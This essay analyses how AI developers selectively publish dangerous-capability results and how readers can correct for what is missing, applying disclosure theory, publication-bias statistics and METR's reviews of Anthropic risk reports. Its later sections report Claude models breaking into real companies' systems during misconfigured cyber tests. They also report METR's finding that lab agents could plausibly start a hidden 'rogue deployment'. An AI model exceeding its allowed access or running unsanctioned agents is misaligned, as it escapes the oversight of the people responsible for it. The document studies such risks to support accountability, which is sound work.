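Publishing a result can also do damage, for instance by helping an attacker. Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem, involving "proprietary" information, whose release could affect a firm's future earnings. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers who hold such information disclose selectively.

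In the simplest case, publishing has a fixed cost c, measured on the same scale as the safety score, and everyone knows that the developer has a result. The developer will publish only if its score minus c is higher than the average hidden score. At the cutoff t, the two are equal, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c. If c is 0.1, developers will withhold every score below 0.2. A missing result still indicates a lower score on average, but readers no longer have to assume a score of 0.

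The reason for silence can also affect how an audience should value what it can't see. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) compares a manager who is silent because disclosure is costly with one who may have no information. Both disclose only sufficiently good news. In the model, the firm's shares trade below expected cash flows in the first case but can trade above them in the second.

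Publishing dangerous-capability results is harmful mainly when the results are alarming. Suppose a developer publishes every safety score above 0.3 and withholds lower ones purely for security. Anyone who knows this policy, including an attacker, can infer that a missing score is below 0.3, whatever the developer's reason for withholding it.

To keep its silence from revealing an alarming result, a developer would have to withhold some reassuring results too. If it withheld every score below 0.3 and half of those above, chosen at random, an unpublished score would have a 46% chance of being below 0.3, compared with 30% before anyone knew whether the developer would publish. This policy hides alarming results fairly well, but it also deprives the public of a lot of reassuring evidence. Without such a policy, if a company that usually publishes reassuring results publishes none for biology,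 that is a fairly strong hint that the biology result was alarming.

Security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding scores. A working protocol or a list of the model's most useful answers could help a bioterrorist, while a single percentage on a private test reveals much less. If a developer cites security for withholding a score it could have published without obvious danger, readers have more reason to suspect another motive.

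### Audiences that want opposite news

Unravelling also requires readers to know which way the developer wants to push their beliefs. Apple sellers always want buyers to expect more apples, but Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out in *From Design to Disclosure* that many people with private information are in a different position. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much she would pay gains nothing, because the seller will then charge her that amount. They find that when the sender never gains by revealing everything, almost any degree of disclosure can be stable, from full openness to complete silence.

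Their model assumes a single audience, but a developer has several, such as regulators and investors. Readers may not know whose opinion the developer cared about most when it decided what to publish.

Assume again that every developer has a safety score and could publish it at no cost. Half of them want to look safe, and the other half want to look powerful and so prefer a low safety score. Readers can't tell which are which. The developers who want to look safe will hide scores below 0.5, and those who want to look powerful will hide scores above 0.5. Readers should then expect a score of 0.5 from a silent developer, the same as they expected before it chose silence. Half of all the results stay hidden, and sceptical readers can do nothing to make developers publish them.

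If readers think there is an 80% chance that a developer mainly wants to look safe, the same reasoning gives an expected score of one-third when the developer reports no result. Silence is then some evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than Grossman's argument would imply. A developer might also want to look capable while staying under a threshold that would require costly safeguards. It would then hide both its most alarming and its least impressive results, and readers could not tell from its silence which kind was missing.

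A reader can sometimes tell from the circumstances whether a company cared more about how regulators or customers would react. If the company is waiting for a government to approve a release and its report has no hacking score, the more likely explanation is that the score was alarming or that nobody ran the test. If it has just started selling a cybersecurity product, it would have wanted to advertise a high score, so the missing score may have been mediocre.

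## Can statistical methods correct for the missing results?

Selective publication has been a problem in medicine and the social sciences for decades, and statisticians have developed many methods to deal with it. Some methods estimate the selection rule from the published results and then correct for its effect. Others bound how far the missing results could change the conclusion, without estimating the rule. Estimating the rule requires many comparable results, which a single model report rarely contains. Bounds need much less data, but they are often wide, and most require the reader to know how many results are missing.

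### Estimating the selection rule

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, start from a population of studies, published or not. Each study has a true effect and produces an estimate that follows a bell curve around it. Z is the estimate divided by its standard error, and p(Z) is the chance that a study with that result reaches print. This is the same function that Scargle called S and regarded as unknowable. If ω is the true effect, also measured in standard errors, the published results have the density

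f(z | ω) = p(z) φ(z − ω) / E[p(Z) | ω],

where φ is the standard bell curve and the denominator is the average chance of publication for a study with that true effect. Selection reweights the bell curve, so the results that journals favour are more common in print than they were in the laboratory.

Readers who know p can reverse the reweighting. The corrected estimate is the true effect, ω, for which the published result would be the median of all published results from studies with that effect. Suppose journals print every result with Z above 1.96 or below −1.96, and one in ten of the rest. A study with a true effect of 1 has about a 17% chance of passing one of those cutoffs, and half of the published results from such studies will be above 2.14. A reader who sees a Z of 2.14 should therefore estimate a true effect of 1, less than half the printed figure. The correction barely changes very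 large values of Z.

The correction depends only on how likely some results are to be published compared with others. If journals halved all their acceptance rates, the published results would have the same distribution. Readers can therefore correct the estimates without knowing how many studies are missing, but they can't use the method to work out that number.

Andrews and Kasy show two ways to estimate p, one of which uses replications. Suppose other scientists repeat every published experiment with the same design and sample size, and report every result. Without selection, originals and repeats would be interchangeable, so pairs in which only the original is significant should be about as common as pairs in which only the repeat is. If only the original is significant in 40 pairs and only the repeat is significant in four, significant results were about ten times as likely to be published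 as insignificant ones.

An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), applies the correction to 18 laboratory experiments that another team had repeated, all from two leading economics journals. Andrews and Kasy estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones. Two of the 18 original 95% confidence intervals included zero, but after the correction 12 did. The team had chosen each paper's most important significant finding to repeat, so the 2.9% reflects that choice as well as the decisions of authors and journals.

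The other method needs studies of varying precision but no replications. If the true effects are unrelated to precision, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise. If they don't, the difference shows how results were selected. For the same 18 experiments, this method gave an estimate of 3.8%, close to the one from replications. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. For mass deworming programmes, selection seemed to favour studies without a significant effect, though the data were also consistent with no selection.

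A funnel plot is a simpler use of the same idea. The analyst plots each study's estimate against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster around the true effect and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, which gives the plot the shape of a funnel. If one side of the wide end is empty, small studies with unwelcome results may be missing. But small studies can also find different effects from large ones for legitimate reasons. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) gives the example of a very effective treatment so expensive that researchers can only afford to test it on a few patients. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook against equating a lopsided funnel with publication bias, and says the plots are meant for reviews with enough studies.

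### Why a model report seldom has the right data

Suppose the report on Heron contains 14 results, covering biology, hacking and AI research. With so few results, it would be hard to estimate the developer's rule for choosing which to publish. Andrews and Kasy had 18 experiments and modeled a rule with just one step, at the usual significance cutoff, yet their estimate of 2.9% had a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A developer's rule could easily have more steps, since the developer might publish high scores in hacking but withhold them in biology.

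The tests don't have to measure the same thing. The 18 economics experiments studied different questions, and the method allows each to have its own true effect. However, the method requires a Z for every result and one rule for all of them. For a test with a stated threshold, a reader could use the distance between the score and the threshold, in standard errors, as Z. Many tests have no stated threshold, and an expert's opinion of a model's plan for an attack has no standard error.

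The assumption about precision is probably wrong for these tests. Long, hard tasks are expensive, so developers run fewer attempts at them. A quiz with hundreds of questions tends to have a small standard error and a high score, while a simulated network attack tried five times will have a large standard error and a low score, so the funnel plot would be lopsided even if the developer had published every result.

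Replications would help, but outsiders can seldom repeat a private weapons test, and when they can repeat a test, they often use different settings. The large gap between Google's two RE-Bench scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a change of scoring method, not from selective reporting.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared pooled estimates from the published literature on 15 psychological effects with the results of large replications run in many laboratories at once. The published estimates were about three times as large and remained considerably larger after several standard corrections for publication bias, so Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections don't work well enough. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues replied in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*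 (2022) that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the whole gap. When two of them repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first found an effect of 0.17, far below the original 1.49. After they removed a few small differences from the original method, they got 0.71.

Analysts could get more data by pooling reports from many developers, but they would then be estimating an average of the rules developers use to choose which results to report. Opposite kinds of selection could cancel out in that average, and it would be a poor guide to what any one developer left out.

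Even a perfect correction for missing results would not fix faults in the tests themselves. Andrews and Kasy point out that if a study's design is biased, their method recovers the true effect plus the design's bias. If Heron's developer used weak prompts throughout, the corrected score would accurately measure only what Heron can do with those prompts.

### How many hidden results would overturn a finding?

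Rosenthal avoided estimating the selection rule by asking how large the file drawer would have to be to cancel a published finding. To combine k studies, he added their Z values and divided by √k. If the sum stays the same while N unpublished studies with an average Z of zero join the total, the combined result falls to ΣZ/√(N + k). Setting this equal to the significance cutoff and solving for N gives what later writers called the fail-safe number:

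N = (ΣZ)² / Z_α² − k,

where Z_α is 1.645 for the usual 5% level. Rosenthal suggested that readers need not worry much about publication bias if N is greater than 5k + 10.

Suppose ten published studies have an average Z of 1.5. Their Z values sum to 15, so N is 225/2.706 − 10, or about 73. This is above the threshold of 5 × 10 + 10 = 60, so the finding passes.

The method is easy to use and became very popular, but Scargle and others found a serious flaw in it. Rosenthal's formula assumes that the unpublished studies have an average Z of zero, but selection leaves them with a negative average. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) describes an alternative from Iyengar and Greenhouse, who assumed that every significant result had been published. The unpublished studies then have an average Z of −0.11 at the 5% level. This cuts the number of hidden studies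 needed in the example from 73 to about 36, and the finding no longer passes. If the hidden studies average −0.5, only 14 are needed.

Scargle also applied the formula to his example of 50 published and 950 unpublished studies of an effect that does not exist. The formula implies that it would take nearly 3,900 unpublished studies to cancel the finding. That is far above the threshold of 260 set by Rosenthal's rule of thumb, so the false finding would easily pass the test, even though the 950 unpublished studies are enough to explain all the published results.

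Fragkos and colleagues add that the fail-safe number concerns only whether an effect is zero, not how large it would be with the missing studies included. Size matters for dangerous capabilities because even a harmless model may score above zero on a hacking test.

The fail-safe number is even less useful for a claim that a model lacks an ability. Rosenthal worried that many unpublished null results would dilute a positive one, but a single hidden result is enough to refute a claim of inability if it is a genuine success, however many failures the developer has published.

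### Bounds from a known number of tests

A reader who knows how many tests a developer ran can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of alarming results. Suppose the developer ran 20 tests on Heron and published 14, of which three were alarming. If all six missing results are reassuring, 3 of 20 are alarming, or 15%. If all six are alarming, 9 of 20 are, or 45%. The true share must lie within this range, however the developer chose which results to publish. The width of the range always equals the share of results that are missing, which here is 30%.

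Without the total number of tests, this reasoning barely narrows the share that were alarming. If there were 100 tests, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 89%, and with more tests the range would approach 0% to 100%. The 14 published results show that Heron had at least three alarming results, but they put no useful upper limit on the number or the share.

A reader can narrow the range by making assumptions. Assuming that the missing tests are at least as likely to be alarming as the published ones raises the lower limit from 15% to 21% (3/14). Also assuming that they are at most twice as likely lowers the upper limit to 28%. Together, these assumptions narrow the range from 30 points to seven, but nothing in the report supports the factor of two. The reader would have to defend it with other evidence, such as the developer's past behaviour.

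These figures also give every test equal weight. If one of the six missing results came from the only realistic test of bioweapons planning, it could matter more than the other 19 together. In that case, a low share of alarming results would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

A bound on an average score can be tighter if the results come from repeated runs of the same test. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, explain a method that Copas and Jackson introduced in 2004. It assumes that results follow a bell curve and that more precise studies are at least as likely to reach print as less precise ones. If all the studies are equally precise, the selection can shift the published average by at most

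φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p × standard deviation,

where p is now the share of studies that are published and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of results below it. The shift is largest when the developer withholds all the highest results, or all the lowest.

With 14 of 20 runs published, p is 0.7 and the largest shift is about half a standard deviation. One run of Heron's 50-task hacking test had a standard error of 6.9 points, so selection could lower the published average by up to about 3.4 points if the runs are independent. If the developer had published only one run in ten, the limit would be about 12 points.

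This limit grows much more slowly than the range for the alarming share because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which makes extreme results rare. That assumption is reasonable for repeated runs of one model on one test, but not for 20 dissimilar tests or for variants with very different training, where one hidden score could be far above the rest.

The assumption about precision doesn't matter when every run has the same number of tasks, but it can fail for studies of different sizes. Hu and colleagues found that some common selection rules based on Z violate it, and they developed a wider bound that covers those rules. Both bounds still require the number of missing studies, or a guess at it.

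### Keeping only the unwelcome results

Mathur describes a worst-case method that doesn't need this number. The analyst decides which results authors and journals would prefer to publish, usually significant ones in the hoped-for direction, then discards them and pools the rest. If the remaining studies still support the conclusion, no amount of selection in favour of the preferred results could have created it.

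The correction works like reweighting a survey that reached too few young people. If preferred results were three times as likely to be published as other results, each of the other results should count three times. As the assumed preference grows, the other results get more weight, and in the limit the estimate depends only on them.

Mathur applied the method to 99 trials of a needle designed to cause fewer headaches after a lumbar puncture. Together, the trials showed half the risk of headache found with conventional needles. When Mathur dropped the 31 trials that significantly favoured the new needles, the other 68 still showed a 29% lower risk, so this kind of selection can't explain the benefit. For a group of cancer drugs, the pooled estimate showed an 18% reduction in the rate of disease progression or death, but the results that didn't significantly favour the drugs showed a 3% increase,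 with a margin of error that included no effect.

An unfavorable worst-case estimate doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, since real selection is seldom as severe as the method assumes. Across a sample of meta-analyses from many fields, the worst-case estimate still pointed in the same direction as the original in 66% of cases. When Lewis and colleagues applied the method to 13 of the psychological effects in the dispute described above, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. For 62% of them, even the worst-case estimate was larger than the replication's, which suggests that selective publication was not the only cause of the gap.

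A developer making a safety claim would prefer to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so a reader can estimate the worst case by discarding the reassuring results and averaging only the alarming ones. Suppose the 14 published results are success rates on similar hacking tests, and the developer's threshold is an average of 35%. The 11 reassuring results average 10% and the three alarming ones 45%, so the overall average is 17.5%. If the developer was five times as likely to publish a reassuring result as an alarming one, each alarming result should count five times, which raises the average to about 30%. The worst-case average is 45%, which is above the threshold.

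The most useful figure may be how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. The corrected average would pass 35% only if reassuring results were more than nine times as likely to be published as other results. Judging whether such strong selection is plausible is easier than estimating its exact strength.

The adapted method loses much of what made the original useful. In the needle trials, an unwelcome result could still lean towards a benefit without being significant, so the 68 remaining trials could support the conclusion. But if "alarming" means above the threshold, the average of the alarming results must also be above it, so the worst case will always contradict a claim that the model is below the threshold. A reader can avoid this by setting a warning level below the threshold. For example, if every score above 20% counted as alarming and those scores averaged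 28%, the claim that the average is below 35% would hold even in the worst case.

The method also assumes that the published unwelcome results are a fair sample of all the unwelcome results. But developers have good security reasons to withhold the most alarming results and publish the milder ones. If they do, even the worst-case estimate will be too optimistic. And the method can't be applied to a report with no unwelcome results, which is the kind of report a reader would most want to check.

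Deciding which results to discard requires knowing the developer's motive. If a company wants to advertise its model's hacking skill, the reader should discard the alarming results rather than the reassuring ones. This decision is usually easy in medicine, but for a model report it may be little more than a guess.

### How many hidden variants can a claim survive?

Yang and Chen combine a bound with a detailed model of how scores vary. They consider a company that privately tests k variants and submits the one with the highest score to a leaderboard, where it ranks ahead of a rival. Outsiders can see the two published scores but not k. Yang and Chen ask how large k could be before luck alone could plausibly explain the lead.

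In their model, measured in standard errors, the scores are

variant v: μ_v + √ρ_b Z₀ + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) F + √(1 − ρ_w) ε_v

rival: μ_q + √ρ_b Z₀ + √(1 − ρ_b) ε_q.

The μ terms are true abilities and the other terms are luck. Z₀ is luck that all models share because they answer the same questions, F is luck that only the company's variants share, and each ε is luck specific to one model. The correlation between any two variants is ρ_w, and the correlation between a variant and the rival is ρ_b. Since Z₀ raises or lowers every score equally, it doesn't affect the lead.

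The calculation then assumes the situation in which luck is most likely to produce a lead without any variant being truly better, which is when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival. The chance of a lead greater than m is

P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. G combines the variants' shared luck with the rival's luck. For a given G, raising Φ to the power k gives the chance that all k variants stay below m, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds it. The E means an average over all values of G.

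A lead has statistical support if this chance is at most 5%. The sensitivity curve shows the largest number of variants, k, at which the lead still has support for each possible value of the correlation ρ_w. If the curve has a height of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead would have support even if the company had tested 17 variants, provided every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27 variants correlated at 0.56, it would not. The curve does not show how many variants the company actually tested.

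Higher correlations make a lead easier to support, because a company can't exploit luck that its variants share. The table shows the lead a company would need if it had tested 27 variants, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the rival. Singh and colleagues traced that number of variants to Meta. A company that tested only one model would need a lead of 1.64 standard errors.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Number of independent variants with the same effect |
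|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Readers have to use the lowest correlation rather than the average. A company with 26 near-copies and one very different variant would have a high average correlation, but the different variant would still give it a second real chance at a lucky score.

Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions. They compared each model with the next one down from a different organisation, giving 394 claims that one model was better than another. Before correcting for hidden variants, 391 of these claims lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the lead needed to pass even a single test.

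This result reflects crowded leaderboards much more than selective reporting. When hundreds of models compete on one scale, models with adjacent ranks will nearly always score too close together to separate, even if every company submitted the only model it had. The 391 higher-ranked models may still have been better, but their leads were too small to prove it.

Hidden selection matters for the few leads that are large enough to pass an ordinary test. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If the company had tested 27 variants, the lowest correlation among them would have to be at least 0.69 for the lead to remain statistically supported, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimated quantities. In 12 public families of related models, the lowest correlation within each family ranged from about 0.57 to 0.79. A private family could be more alike than any of these, but an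 outsider has no particular reason to assume so. The third-placed model's lead would lose its support if the company had tested three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors would remain supported with 27 variants if the lowest correlation among them was at least 0.56.

### From a leaderboard lead to a safety threshold

To apply the curve to a claim that Heron is below a threshold, a reader would have to reverse the direction, because the developer may have published the lowest of k scores instead of the highest. The margin is then the threshold minus the score. The formula for the highest score also works for the lowest because the bell curve is symmetrical. The threshold replaces the rival's score and has no random variation, so the correlation between the margins is the same as the correlation between the scores.

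Suppose Heron's threshold is a 35% success rate on the 50-task test. For a model exactly at the threshold, the standard error is 6.7 points. If the developer ran the test once, a score of 22% or less would support the claim that Heron is below the threshold. If it ran the test ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs, and published the lowest score, that score would have to be 18% or less, and with 27 runs it would have to be 16% or less. A published score of 18% would stop supporting the claim at eight runs if the runs were independent, and at about 12 if their correlation were 0.5.

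The safety version of the test also has to support a different claim. On a leaderboard, a lead that passes the test shows that at least one of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. The equivalent safety result would show that at least one variant of Heron is below the threshold, which is of little use if the developer releases another. Yang and Chen prove that the same cutoff also limits the chance of wrongly approving the particular variant the company submitted. The safety version therefore works if the developer releases the variant whose score it published, or if all the scores came from repeated runs of the released model. Otherwise, the reader would need evidence about the released model or the most capable variant.

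Outsiders would also have to choose a minimum correlation without seeing the private scores. Public leaderboard correlations come from tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and there is no good reason to expect the same values for bioweapons questions or network attacks. A cautious reader could assume that the runs are independent, but would then reject some sound claims.

The calculation accounts only for luck under the developer's settings. Even if a score of 16% holds up after allowing for 27 hidden runs, it could be far below what Heron could do with better tools or a larger computing budget. The guarantee also requires the developer to have fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. A developer that keeps retraining Heron until it scores below 35% is creating new variants in response to the test, and the curve doesn't cover that case.

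## What was found when outsiders saw more of the record?

People who can see both the published results and a fuller record can measure selection directly instead of inferring it. Researchers have done this thoroughly for antidepressants. For AI there are only a few cases, nearly all from the evaluator METR, and we can learn more from them about which way the hidden evidence pointed than about how much difference it made.

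### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A drug company that wants approval in the US must register in advance every trial it intends to use as evidence, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the results even if no journal publishes them. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials, which involved more than 12,000 patients. The FDA approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004 (Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim, 2022, *Reporting bias in clinical trials*). The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such comparisons. A positive trial is one that showed the drug working.

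| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data, so a doctor who read only the journals would have had to cut the apparent benefit by about 24% to match the FDA's data.

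Even if that doctor had known that 23 trials were missing and assumed that all of them had failed, they would have counted 48 positive trials out of 74, or 65%, which is still well above the FDA's figure. This worst-case bound fails because it takes the published results at face value, and 11 of them contradicted the FDA's reading of the same trial. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* explains how authors turned failures into successes by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping a trial's main outcome with a secondary one. An AI developer could do much the same by deciding after a test whether to report the average score or the best of ten attempts.

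The table also shows roughly how publication depended on a trial's result. A positive trial had a 97% chance of appearing in print as positive, while a trial that was not positive had an 8% chance of appearing as not positive, so positive results were about twelve times as likely to be published accurately.

But no single correction would have suited all 12 drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, while the effect of nefazodone was 41% smaller. Taking 24% off both published effects would have understated fluoxetine's effect and greatly overstated nefazodone's. Counting the missing trials wouldn't have helped much either. Fluoxetine had none, so its 10% difference presumably came from selective reporting within the articles. Funnel plots looked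 normal for all 12 drugs, although almost a third of the trials were unpublished.

Companies also seem to have become more likely to publish unfavourable trials over time. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 trials, made up of the original 74 and 31 of drugs approved after 2008. Companies had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the rest. If both studies classified the older trials in the same way, about 11 of the 16 newer unfavourable trials were published, compared with 14 of the 36 older ones.

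### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the closest equivalent in AI to the outsiders who read a regulator's files, but it sees only what companies agree to show it. It has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examined the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its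 questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. It came to agree because of later evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. This evidence made METR less worried about the model and more critical of the report. Anthropic had not hidden either piece of evidence, so this is more a case of a weak published argument than of selective reporting.

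In the October review, by contrast, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) led Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* considered the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and drew only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

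This is the clearest case so far in which the AI safety evidence a company withheld was more alarming than what it published. Anthropic deserves credit for letting the criticism come out, because it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to the company's comments but did not alter any conclusions.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report's claims about AI research. This time METR had the private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR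 described in the text every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

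Everything Anthropic published on this point was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below two, such as 1.3 or 1.5. A reader as sceptical as Grossman's apple buyers would have guessed just under two, which was almost exactly right.

Sometimes a company overlooks a result and finds it only because it is preparing files for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and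 found no others as serious.

### The acceleration assessment

METR's most important study of a company's private record is also the hardest for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any increase in pace was due to AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try them.

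Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

Readers can see some of the support for the first of these conclusions. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks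 than its rivals' are.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. This is one of very few cases where anyone can quantify the effect of leaving out a set of AI results. The increase is modest compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but the added results strengthened the case for a continuing acceleration more than they changed the estimate.

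Much of the remaining evidence is missing from the published assessment. METR said it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

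The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The benchmark analysis supports the estimate of a doubling. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz notes that its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress is redacted too. The public therefore has little more than METR's word for the 80% figure.

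Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from the benchmarks alone. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The hidden material seems to have influenced METR's view of the causes more than its estimate of the speed.

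Seeing inside the company appears to have changed some minds. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This surprised Mowshowitz, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published some six weeks earlier, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

The missing evidence matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders can follow that reasoning but can't settle the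 question, because the estimated rate is right at the threshold and the evidence about the cause is redacted.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the only one of these exercises to include several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then wrote a joint report.

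METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make such a deployment very hard to shut down. Much of the evidence about internal models came from the companies, so an outsider with only model reports would have found it hard to reach either conclusion.

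The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Until they had approved some of that information for inclusion, they could also leave the project without anyone announcing it, which METR calls a silent exit.

A company that disliked its private report could have silently withdrawn, and the public would have seen a report on only the companies that stayed. Readers therefore can't tell whether more than four companies started. METR had a practical reason for offering this option, since some companies might otherwise have refused to take part, but as a result the four can't be taken to represent the industry.

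### What a redaction statement is worth

METR's recent publications open with statements about redactions, which vary considerably. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In the acceleration assessment, most of the best evidence was redacted.

A redaction statement, which ordinary model reports lack, comes from someone who has seen both the full and the published versions. If that person says nothing important is missing, readers can treat the published evidence as roughly what the evaluator relied on and check whether the conclusion follows from it. If it doesn't, they have found a mistake in reasoning. If the person says important evidence is missing, readers can't make that check and have to treat the conclusion as a kind of expert testimony.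 The testimony may still be good, but Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers of the acceleration assessment have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Even a statement of "no redactions", which is the more reassuring kind, means only that the company removed nothing from the evaluator's text. Jurkovic and colleagues had still read an internal report that the public had not. Redaction statements also cannot cover evidence that the company never showed the evaluator.

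"Important" also means important to the evaluator's own conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR called this a subjective judgement and said that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, without triggering any special notice. METR assessed the four companies together and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so the redactions it considered unimportant might include everything a reader would need to tell which company had the weakest monitoring.

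### Is METR too close to the companies?

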